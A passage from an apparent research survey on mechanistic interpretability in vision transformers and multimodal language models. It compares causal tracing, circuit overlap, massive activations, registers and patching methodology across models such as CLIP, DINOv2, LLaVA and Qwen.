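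The CLIP and GPT experiments measure different things, which may be why the CLIP result looks like the reverse of the GPT one, where middle-layer MLPs were the main discovery. Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects, meaning what a component itself writes to the class token. In GPT, the important MLPs write to the subject's last token, and later attention layers move the result to the end of the prompt. A direct-effect analysis of GPT's final token would therefore miss those MLPs too. In CLIP, the late attention heads read from patches that earlier MLPs have already processed, so the MLPs may still matter a lot. The two models demonstrably share the last stage, in which late attention brings information to the position where the model reads its output.

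The attention terms can be split further. The contribution of patch *i* through head *h* of layer *l* is

c(i, l, h) = P · α · W · z

where α is the share of attention that the class token gives to the patch, W is the head's value-and-output matrix, and z is the patch's current state. Summing over patches gives the contribution of a head, and summing over heads and layers gives the contribution of a patch. All these vectors lie in the space shared with text, so researchers can compare them with sentences.

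Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It takes a head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions generated with ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction captures the most variance in the contributions, removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. ViT-L still reached 72.8% accuracy when each of the 64 heads in its last four layers was limited to the directions of 60 descriptions and everything else was replaced by its average.

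Some heads had clear roles. One specialized in shapes, and its top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Others specialized in colours, textures, counting, letters or places. Many heads had no clear role, perhaps because the pool of descriptions lacked the right one or because several heads work together.

A test with the Waterbirds dataset supports the labels for places. The dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of both kinds, and models tend to misclassify a water bird on land. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the heads they had labelled as location heads and recorded accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads and kept the best of five trials:

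| CLIP model | Unmodified | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The labels clearly help in ViT-L, the model whose heads the paper describes in detail. In ViT-B, the best random removal achieved more than half of the improvement.

The patch contributions also outlined objects well, correctly assigning 75.2% of pixels to object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method tested. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation in *Where To Look?*, but late heads may read mainly from the object's patches even though restoring a single patch elsewhere can recover much of the similarity. The images also differ, since a query like "the lady with the blue shirt" has to pick out one person, whereas the outlines only have to separate an object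 from its background.

### The same decomposition beyond CLIP

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) repeated the analysis on five other models. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on images with class labels, and DINO and DINOv2 on images alone. Swin limits attention to windows of the image, and MaxViT mixes attention with convolutions.

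They had to solve two problems. First, the simple sum above doesn't fit models that merge patches or pool them at the end, so they wrote a program that works backwards from the output and splits every linear operation into its summands until it reaches a nonlinear one. Second, these models have no text encoder, so they trained a linear map into CLIP's space for each component. They kept each map close to a rotation so that it would not change which features dominate in the component.

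The method transferred, but the claim that a few late layers make nearly all of the direct contribution to the output did not hold in every model. In CLIP and DINOv2, removing the last few layers' contributions quickly reduced ImageNet accuracy to zero. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after the contributions of more than half of the layers were removed. MaxViT lost almost no accuracy when the contributions of its last four layers were removed. The first few layers contributed little directly in any of the models.

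Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP, DeiT and DINO models in this test all use the same basic design (ViT-B/16). Balasubramanian and colleagues point to training data, since the four models with redundant layers all learned from ImageNet and the other two did not. The comparison between DINO and DINOv2 fits this explanation, because neither used labels. But DINOv2 also adds a training objective, and the test was ImageNet classification, which may favour models trained on ImageNet.

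The roles of individual heads also became less distinct. Several components often encoded the same feature, and in Swin and MaxViT single components hardly responded to any one feature, but combinations of them encoded features well. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore replaced labels with a score for each pair of component and feature. The score is the correlation, over many images, between the component's contribution to a feature such as "pattern" and the whole model's representation of that feature.

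Text labels for DeiT, a model that never saw text, contain real information but are rough. They can be checked because DeiT's own classification layer can also label its components. On average, 18.5% of the ten labels obtained through CLIP's space matched the ten from the classification layer, compared with 8% when a single map served for all components and about 1% expected by chance. The labels are also restricted to late layers. According to *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, an essay by a vision researcher, internal states start to align with the output space only at around layer 9 of a 12-layer vision transformer, so this technique cannot label the middle layers, where GPT's early site lies.

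Removing components still worked as an intervention. When Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the ten components most specific to location, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose in all six models, including from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. Some of this gain may come from removing components in general, since random removal also helped in Gandelsman and colleagues' experiments.

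Convolutional versions of CLIP need a finer decomposition. They have attention heads only in a final pooling layer, and each of these few heads encodes several concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) therefore split the output into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head.

### Which layers do editors of vision transformers choose?

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for where in an image classifier a small change best corrects a mistake. They collected 100 volleyball pictures that a 12-layer vision transformer classified as basketball. For each picture, they retrained only the MLPs or only the attention modules in three consecutive layers, then checked whether the correction extended to similar pictures and whether unrelated predictions stayed the same.

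Editing the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 gave the best compromise, while editing attention disturbed unrelated predictions. The advantage of MLPs over attention matches the language-model results, but the depth does not match the reference case. Layers 8 to 10 of 12 are roughly two thirds to five sixths of the way up, while the early site in GPT-2 XL peaked at layer 15 of 48, less than a third of the way up. Editing methods for language models also differ in depth. ROME changes a middle MLP, and MEND changes the last three.

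This comparison is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues selected layers by how well editing them corrected one type of error, and did not trace where the model processes a volleyball. Correcting a confusion between two classes is also a different task from replacing a stored fact.

Within the three chosen layers, they trained a second network to select which weights to change for a given picture. Its selections overlapped strongly for pictures with the same type of error and much less for pictures with different types. However, random selections of the same size were clearly worse than the network's only when the edit covered less than 1.65% of the model's weights.

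ROME did poorly in this test. Like most methods, it could correct the given picture, but the correction rarely extended to similar ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ROME's design for GPT. The choice of layer could also explain it, because they applied ROME to the last MLP rather than to the middle layer it uses in GPT or to one of the layers their own search had favoured. A fairer test would run ROME on layers 8 to 10.

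### Very large activations in both modalities

The best candidate for a property shared by language and vision models is an oddity in how they use a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of numbers in a language model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, a middle layer contains about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2, but up to four are enormous, the largest around 2,600. These enormous values always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

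These massive activations behave like constants. Setting all four to zero in one layer lowered the model's average score on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average over other texts left it at 68.94%. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them, and this attention adds nearly the same vector to every other token, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with explicit constants built into its attention, the massive activations did not develop.

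In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some tokens in vision transformers have vectors about ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, about 2% of tokens are this long, and they stand out starting around layer 15. They appear in patches that resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what information the tokens contain. The long vectors were worse than normal ones for predicting a patch's position (22.8% accuracy versus 41.7%), but far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, classifiers reached 79.1% accuracy with one long vector and 17.1% with one normal vector. They concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store global information. When they trained models with a few extra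 blank tokens, called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches.

Sun and colleagues also examined vision transformers and interpreted these tokens differently. They found massive activations in many of the models, in fixed coordinates but at varying patches. They argued that both these activations and the registers act as constants that don't depend on the image.

The two interpretations are more compatible than they seem. A few very large entries in a token's vector could be the same for every image, while the rest describe the particular image. The large entries would explain why the token attracts attention, and the rest would explain why a classifier can identify an aircraft from it. It is still unknown whether the model uses these tokens to store information.

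Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested the original claims on more models. Long vectors also occurred in small models, so size is not the deciding factor. Their role was less general. For each model, the replication compared ImageNet accuracy from one normal token and from one token in the longest 2%:

| Model | Normal token | Long-vector token |
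|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 serves as a control, because its longest 2% of token vectors are not unusually long. Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions, do not follow the pattern. In PVT, the long vectors were worse for classification but predicted their position perfectly, possibly because they cluster in particular regions. The replication also found tokens in DINOv2-L that attract a lot of attention but do not have long vectors.

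Later work suggests that the immediate cause is similar in both modalities. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in CLIP and DINOv2 to a small set of neurons, and counteracted the problem without retraining by editing those neurons' activations. The paper cites work on language models that likewise traced attention-attracting tokens to a few neurons and removed the effect by zeroing those neurons. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) also found that when the massive tokens in vision transformers were masked, other tokens took over their role.

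Sun and colleagues' account offers a plausible reason why the position differs. Under a causal mask, only the first token is visible from every position, which makes it a convenient place for a constant. In a vision transformer, every patch is visible from every position, so any patch with little content can hold the constant. It is unknown why training produces these tokens in some vision models but not others, and Baxevanakis and colleagues call their origin an open question.

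Tokens of this kind could also explain some of the off-object effects in *Where To Look?*. If background patches hold information about the whole image, restoring one should recover part of the similarity score. Repeating the tracing on a CLIP model trained with registers would test this.

### Do visual features take the form of directions?

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 to find out what these unusual tokens contain, then had a multimodal model caption the patches that activated each feature most. Features from registers fell into high-level categories, while features from long-vector patches mostly concerned background and texture. This seems to contradict the finding that those patches hold global information. But captions describe what is visible in a patch, and these patches lie in the background, so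 they would likely get background captions whatever else their tokens contain. A second analysis, which projected the activations into CLIP's space, gave a similar result, so the captions alone are less likely to explain the finding.

A feature with a clear label may still have no effect on the output. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities* gives the example of a pie feature in a small CLIP model. The model might not use this feature to classify pies, and switching it off would show whether it does. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* reports that sparse autoencoders do worse than supervised methods at controlling models, and that their use for controlling multimodal models still needs validation.

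A more basic objection concerns what a sparse autoencoder assumes. It approximates an activation *x* as a sum of a few fixed directions, each with its own strength:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO, proposes a different geometry, which it calls the Minkowski representation hypothesis. An activation is still a sum, but each term is a point inside a bounded region, and the corners of that region are typical examples:

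x = p₁ + p₂ + …, where each p = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The *a*'s are the corners, and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to 1. In an invented example, a region has the corners "dog", "cat" and "fox", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the weight of "dog" to 0.7 forces the other two down to a total of 0.3, and it can never exceed 1. If "dog" were a direction, its strength could grow without limit and without affecting "cat".

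The argument for this geometry comes from attention. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies in the region between them. Attention adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the sum of their regions. MLPs add vectors that are not such averages, so the argument makes the geometry plausible for a whole layer but doesn't prove it.

The argument also applies to language models, since the attention heads in GPT compute the same kind of average. If the hypothesis is right about DINO, researchers should test it in language models too, where much of the work on features assumes that they are directions. If true, the hypothesis would also limit steering, because adding a large multiple of a vector could push an activation past the corner of its region, into states that the model never produces on its own.

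## Do multimodal language models reuse the language model's mechanisms?

Unlike a vision encoder, a multimodal language model can complete a sentence about the Space Needle. LLaVA, a widely used open model that combines a CLIP encoder with a language model based on Llama, can take either the name "Space Needle" or a photograph of the tower as input. Researchers can therefore change the modality while keeping the weights the same, which they can't do when comparing GPT with an image generator.

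According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, interpretability methods developed for language models can be extended to multimodal models with moderate adjustments. Causal tracing, for example, had to be adjusted for prompts that included an image.

### Causal tracing with a picture in the prompt

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) traced factual recall in LLaVA-7B and the smaller multimodal Phi-2. They first tried the usual method, which adds noise to input tokens and then restores the original activations in selected layers. A name rarely has more than a few tokens, but a picture has 576 in LLaVA and 729 in multimodal Phi-2. When they added noise to all the picture's tokens, even restoring ten layers at a time did not recover the answer.

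They therefore left the picture alone and changed the words that refer to it:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a picture of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?"
2. In the corrupted run, "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question no longer depends on the picture, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researchers put back clean MLP or attention outputs at one token and a few neighbouring layers.

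Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from earlier and fewer layers than language models do. In LLaVA, the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects, at the words that refer to the picture. In the language model LLaVA is built on, the MLPs of layers 4 to 7 had the largest effects when the question named the subject. Restoring a single layer was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, while the language model needed at least five. Multimodal Phi-2 also had early causal MLPs.

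The shift from layers 4–7 to layers 1–4 may instead reflect a difference between the two tasks. When the question is about the picture, the picture is intact in all three runs, and the corruption only removes the phrase that directs the model to it. Restoring an early MLP output at "this building" may just direct the model back to the picture, and the model could then recognise the tower and retrieve its city in any later layer. When the question names the Space Needle, the restored state has to carry information about the Space Needle itself.

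Basu and colleagues also calculated how much each visual token contributes, through attention, to the words "this building". In the first attention layer, the largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image, but they cover only the bottom row and a half of the picture, because the tokens form a 24 × 24 grid read row by row. They are also the visual tokens closest to the question, which alone might explain their large contributions. This analysis only measured contributions, and blocking the tokens would show whether the answer depends on them.

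The next stage looks more like the one in GPT. Attention in the middle layers, mainly 16 and 17, carries information from "this building" to the end of the question. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes a similar order in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where information moves from the image to the question's tokens in early layers, and later from those tokens to the last token.

### The same task in words and in pictures

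Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared whole circuits instead of single sites. They wrote five tasks, each in a text version and a picture version:

- counting one kind of object in a list or a picture
- solving a sum, either typed or drawn as an image
- naming the colour of, say, the third object in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, such as which sport an athlete plays
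- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

The three models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, usually did better with text. Pixtral, for example, answered 83.4% of the factual questions correctly when it received a name but only 45.0% when it received a picture. (It was better at counting objects in pictures than in lists.)

For each model, task and modality, Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate the importance of each attention head and MLP neuron at every position. As the circuit, they kept the smallest set of top-ranked components with a faithfulness above 80%. The circuits contained on average 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures. They split each circuit into three parts: the data positions (the picture or the text that replaces it), the query positions (the question) and the answer position (the last token).

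To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared components by the number that appear in either one. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. They corrected it for chance with random circuits of the same sizes:

overlap = (IoU − IoU of random circuits) / (1 − IoU of random circuits)

Text and picture circuits overlapped by 18% on average. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the answer position. The 12% is the most surprising figure, because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

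IoU makes the circuits look a little more separate than they are. Two circuits of 100 components each that have 30 in common share 30% of their components, but their IoU is 30/170, or 0.18. Unequal sizes also limit the score. If a text circuit of 7 components lay entirely inside a picture circuit of 15, the IoU would be only 0.47. Some of the difference in size comes from the large number of visual tokens, so size may limit the score less at the query and answer positions.

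Circuits for text tasks also differ from one another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that the most important connections for variants of a single text task overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits for different text tasks shared many heads and whole MLPs, but the overlap between single neurons was at most 0.19, except for two closely related tasks. The 12% at the query positions is low even by these standards, but counting neurons one by one may explain some of the apparent separation.

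*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports a large overlap between the neurons active on reasoning tasks in multimodal models and in text-only mathematics models. This is weaker evidence of reuse because a neuron can be active without affecting the answer, and because one of the main pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes from the same model family.

### Swapping parts between circuits

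Two circuits can do the same thing even if they share no components, so Nikankin and colleagues tested whether parts of the text and picture circuits were interchangeable. For the query positions, they replaced the text circuit's query part with the picture circuit's, kept the text circuit's data and answer parts, and ran a text prompt with everything else disabled. They did the reverse for picture prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores. A swap with random components set the lower limit, and the original circuit set the upper one.

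Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components, but swapping the query or answer parts hardly reduced it. The components that process the question for pictures can therefore also process it for text, although the ranking had mostly selected different ones for text.

This supports the claim that once a multimodal model has processed the image, it completes the task with components that function much like those it uses for text, though many of them are different components. In Trott's terms, the correspondence is functional, so comparing head numbers would miss it. The network seems to contain several sets of components that can each do the later part of the task. Editing or disabling a circuit that is sufficient for the text version might therefore leave the picture version intact. Similarly, a safeguard that researchers have validated only on text might not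 work on images.

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with speech in Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox. Query and answer parts were again interchangeable between modalities, but data parts were not. The overlaps were much higher than for pictures, at 0.54 to 0.68 for the query and 0.66 to 0.89 for the answer. One plausible reason is that the recordings contained the same sentences as the text. In Ultravox, the data parts overlapped by more than 0.40 but could not replace each other, so shared components do not guarantee a shared function.

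None of this explains what the data parts compute. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) began to address this by replacing MLPs in Gemma 3 with transcoders, as *DifFRACT* did in FLUX. It isolated circuits for tasks such as object recognition and counting. However, many nearly identical visual features were active at once, and interpreting the circuits still took a lot of manual work.

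### When do visual tokens come to resemble words?

If visual tokens differ from word tokens when they enter the language model but the later processing of the two is interchangeable, their representations should become more similar somewhere in between. For each visual token, Nikankin and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity to any token of the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these values. The average rose slowly with depth. By the layers where it was high, the question's tokens had already received the information they needed from the image.

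This fits the common view, which *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes as alignment from the middle to the late layers. But the same paper offers evidence that visual tokens are already partly aligned with word embeddings at the input. Considering which text states researchers use for comparison makes the two results easier to reconcile.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) compares three ways of describing a visual token in words. The first finds the word embeddings most similar to the token. The second, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the token's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The third is the paper's own method, also called LatentLens. It runs about three million captions through the language model, stores hidden states from eight layers, and finds the stored states most similar to the visual token. A patch showing a clock tower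 might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 then judged whether the suggested words fitted the patch and its surroundings. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, LatentLens gave fitting words for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% for word embeddings and 24% for the logit lens. In nine of these models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projection and left the language model frozen. Visual tokens were interpretable even when they came from DINOv2, which was trained without text, and a linear projection worked about as well as a more complex one.

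Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input were most similar to text states from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. This may explain why visual and text representations seemed to align only in later layers in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, which compared visual tokens with text only at the same layer. A visual token that resembles a layer-8 text state at the input will score poorly against layer-1 text, even if its content is clear.

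LatentLens found only 33% to 35% of tokens interpretable in two of the larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the content they found affects the model's answers.

How the image enters the network also affects whether visual and text tokens align. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared models that place visual tokens in the input sequence with models that inject visual information at each layer. Visual and text tokens gradually converged in the first kind but remained separate throughout in the second. A result about alignment in LLaVA, which is of the first kind, may therefore not hold for models of the second.

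### Moving late visual states to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues reasoned that if visual tokens come to resemble text too late in the model, inserting their later states at an earlier layer should help. In their technique, back-patching, they run the model on the prompt once and record the visual tokens' states at a later layer. They then run it on the same prompt again, replacing the visual tokens' states at an earlier layer with the recorded ones.

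Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL to 17.8 points for sentiment in Pixtral. It also raised accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

Back-patched tokens pass through some layers twice, so the gain could come from the extra processing alone. As a control, the researchers back-patched text prompts, whose tokens are already in text form. The gains were smaller than for pictures in about 79% of cases, so extra processing is probably not the whole explanation. Repeating the procedure within a run mostly lowered accuracy. The published gains are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best pair of layers for each model and task.

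Factual recall was the exception. In Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, back-patching barely improved it, and the text control gained more for over half the layer pairs. Something other than the late alignment of visual tokens seems to limit recall from images.

### Recalling facts from a picture

*Too Late to Recall* examined this case in 14 multimodal models. The researchers first asked each model what a picture showed and discarded the pictures it failed to recognise. They then asked a factual question about the subject, and compared the result with that of the original language model when it received the name. (For models trained on both modalities from the start, they compared pictures and names within the same model.) Eleven of the 14 recalled fewer facts from pictures, although they knew what they were looking at. The table gives the share of correct answers for five models:

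| Model | Name | Picture | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |

The proposed explanation is that the model has to recognise the subject of a picture before it can retrieve a fact about that subject. If recognition finishes only in the middle layers, the early MLPs that retrieve facts about a named subject have already run. Written reasoning can help because the model writes down the name, which then passes through all the layers as ordinary text.

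Attribution patching supported this account. When given pictures, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same early and late sites that language models have when given names, but three LLaVA models had only the late site.

This seems to contradict the early causal MLPs that Basu and colleagues found in LLaVA, but the two studies corrupted different inputs. *Too Late to Recall* added noise to the picture and left the question unchanged, while Basu and colleagues replaced words in the question, such as "this building". (Noise worked in *Too Late to Recall* because the researchers adjusted its strength for each model and combined the estimated effects over many tokens.) An early MLP that only processes those words would have a large effect when they are replaced and no effect when only the picture changes. If this explains the difference, LLaVA's early MLPs help the model understand what the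 question refers to and don't retrieve facts about the pictured subject.

The researchers also recorded the original language model's early MLP outputs while it read the name, then inserted them into the LLaVA models. They used only questions that the language model had answered correctly and LLaVA wrongly. The insertion corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% at random positions and 13% with back-patching. The early MLPs therefore supply something that LLaVA lacks, but nearly half of the effect did not depend on inserting the outputs at the right position.

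Probes gave similar results. In LLaVA, they could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen they could do so throughout. The probes were applied to the question's tokens, not the visual ones, so the low early accuracy in LLaVA does not show that the visual tokens lacked information about the object. That information may not yet have reached the question's tokens.

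The Mid-Layer Leap might also contribute, since early MLPs would receive visual tokens that resemble the output of much later layers. But it can't be a sufficient explanation, because Krojer and colleagues found it in Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the closely related Qwen2.5-VL-7B does use the early site.

Training is a more likely explanation for the difference. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL both started from an existing language model, but Qwen2.5-VL then received multimodal training on more than four trillion tokens. Gemma 3 learned from images during its original training. A language model with an encoder attached can apparently reuse the early site, but doesn't always do so. Nobody has yet tested the effect of training directly by varying the amount of multimodal training in one model while keeping everything else the same.

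### Models that learn images and text together

Researchers use "natively multimodal" in two senses. *Too Late to Recall* applies the term to any model trained on both images and text from the start, including Gemma 3. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, reserve it for models that also generate images and have neither a pre-trained language model nor a CLIP-like encoder. They studied two of these, Chameleon and Emu3, which turn an image into a sequence of discrete tokens and predict both image and text tokens.

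Image and text states were less similar in Chameleon than in a LLaVA model, even though Chameleon was trained jointly on both modalities. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer in Chameleon but rose to about 0.5 in the LLaVA model.

Chameleon and Emu3 instead pass most information about the image through the special token that marks its end. Serra and colleagues demonstrated this by preventing text tokens from attending either to this token or to all the image tokens before it. These are the scores for captioning photographs:

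| Model | Unmodified | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Copying the end-of-image token's state from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another changed which animal the model preferred in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. Emu3 depends on the token less than Chameleon does. When Emu3 answered questions about images, blocking the image tokens hurt its performance more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

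Janus and VILA-U also generate images but spread the information over many tokens, so generating images is not enough to produce this bottleneck. Both started from a pre-trained language model. Serra and colleagues think training from scratch and an image tokenizer that records low-level detail also contribute. The architecture does not require the bottleneck, because the original model learned to use other tokens when it was fine-tuned with the end-of-image token hidden.

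Even within Chameleon, the depth at which an effect appears does not carry over between model sizes. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that the direction separating visual states from text states affects performance on text-only reasoning tasks. The effect appeared in an early block of the 7-billion-parameter model but in middle and final blocks of the 30-billion-parameter model. Earlier tests on the larger model had missed it because they used synthetic inputs instead of passing images through the model's own tokenizer.

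### When the question comes before the picture

Many prompts place the picture before the question. A causal mask then prevents the visual tokens from depending on the question, so the model has to select the relevant information at the question's tokens. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, reversed the order, showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B pictures of coloured shapes after questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?"

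From the middle layers on, a probe could predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. With control prompts that contained no question, the probe performed at chance. This result was almost inevitable, because without a question nothing in the picture distinguishes a relevant object from an irrelevant one.

The interventions are more informative. Song and colleagues computed a steering vector for relevance by comparing an object's states when the question concerned it and when it did not. Adding this vector to the states of a blue cross could make Qwen count it among the green shapes. In Qwen, the interventions changed about 60% of the answers in the counting task and nearly all in two other tasks, and they worked better than random vectors of the same length. Vectors from one task usually worked in another, although the vector from the spatial task did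 not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the drawings also worked on photographs.

In later layers, a question about shape also strengthened the representation of each object's shape, and a question about colour strengthened the representation of its colour. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's visual tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer.

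The language model therefore changes the visual tokens as well as reading from them. A circuit found with the picture first may be incomplete when the question comes first, even in the same model. It is still unknown whether the relevance vector is a mechanism that the language model had before multimodal training. Researchers could test this by adding the vector to the words for an object in a text-only prompt, ideally in the original Qwen2.5 as well as in Qwen2.5-VL.

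## Is a failed replication a fact about the model or about the measurement?

Two studies of LLaVA models reached different conclusions about whether early MLPs help recall facts from pictures, most likely because one corrupted the picture and the other the question. When two studies also use different models, such a disagreement is easy to mistake for a difference between the models. Many of the comparisons so far combine results from separate papers, each with its own choice of how to corrupt the input, what to restore and how to score the output. Before a difference between two models can count against transfer, researchers need to know how much these choices change the result within one model.

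### Noise or a different subject

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL. They corrupted prompts either with the usual noise or by swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length in tokens (the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, for example). They used 145 pairs of prompts and, at the subject's last token, restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time.

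Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher across window sizes than the peak with replacement. Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba with replaced subjects, so if its early site was weaker than that of GPT-2 XL traced with noise, the difference in corruption method alone could explain it.

No fixed factor converts one method's results into the other's, because which method gives sharper peaks can reverse. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

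Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, since such inputs never appear in training. They tested this on indirect object identification, a standard task where the model must complete a sentence like "After Ann and Tom met, Tom handed a letter to" with "Ann". In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output and normally give it 58% of their attention. Replacing a name made these heads attend to the other name, as they should. Noise split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that control them fully recovered the model's performance after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

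Replacement also has a limit: it can't reveal components that do the same thing in both runs. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about the country they lead reveals the components that distinguish the two people, but not a component that recognizes political leaders in general. The choice of words to corrupt matters for the same reason. In the name task, corrupting the second "Tom" missed at least two of the three known name-copying heads, while corrupting the first two names usually revealed all three.

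### Restoring or disabling

A researcher can restore a component in a corrupted run or disable it in a clean one. Restoring tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back, and disabling tests whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B:

| How the model gets the answer | Restoring A alone | Disabling A alone |
|---|---|---|
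| It needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either A or B is enough | Answer returns | No effect |

Two laboratories studying the same network could therefore disagree completely about A. The second row resembles what Choe and colleagues found in Qwen, where restoring early attention and severing it gave discrepant results, although severing differs somewhat from the plain disabling in the table.

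Some components become active only when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.3. In a model without backups, an identical head would look more than three times as important.

### Direct and total effects

Restoring an activation normally changes everything computed from it. Its total effect includes all these changes, while its direct effect includes only what the component itself contributes to the output. Researchers separate the two with path patching, which sends the restored activation to one chosen destination while every other component still receives the corrupted version.

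Without path patching, a case where component A affects the answer only through component B can look the same as one where A affects it directly and B strengthens or weakens the signal. The contrast between GPT's middle MLPs and CLIP's late attention may also come from the measurement method, since the CLIP study measured only direct effects.

### How many layers at once?

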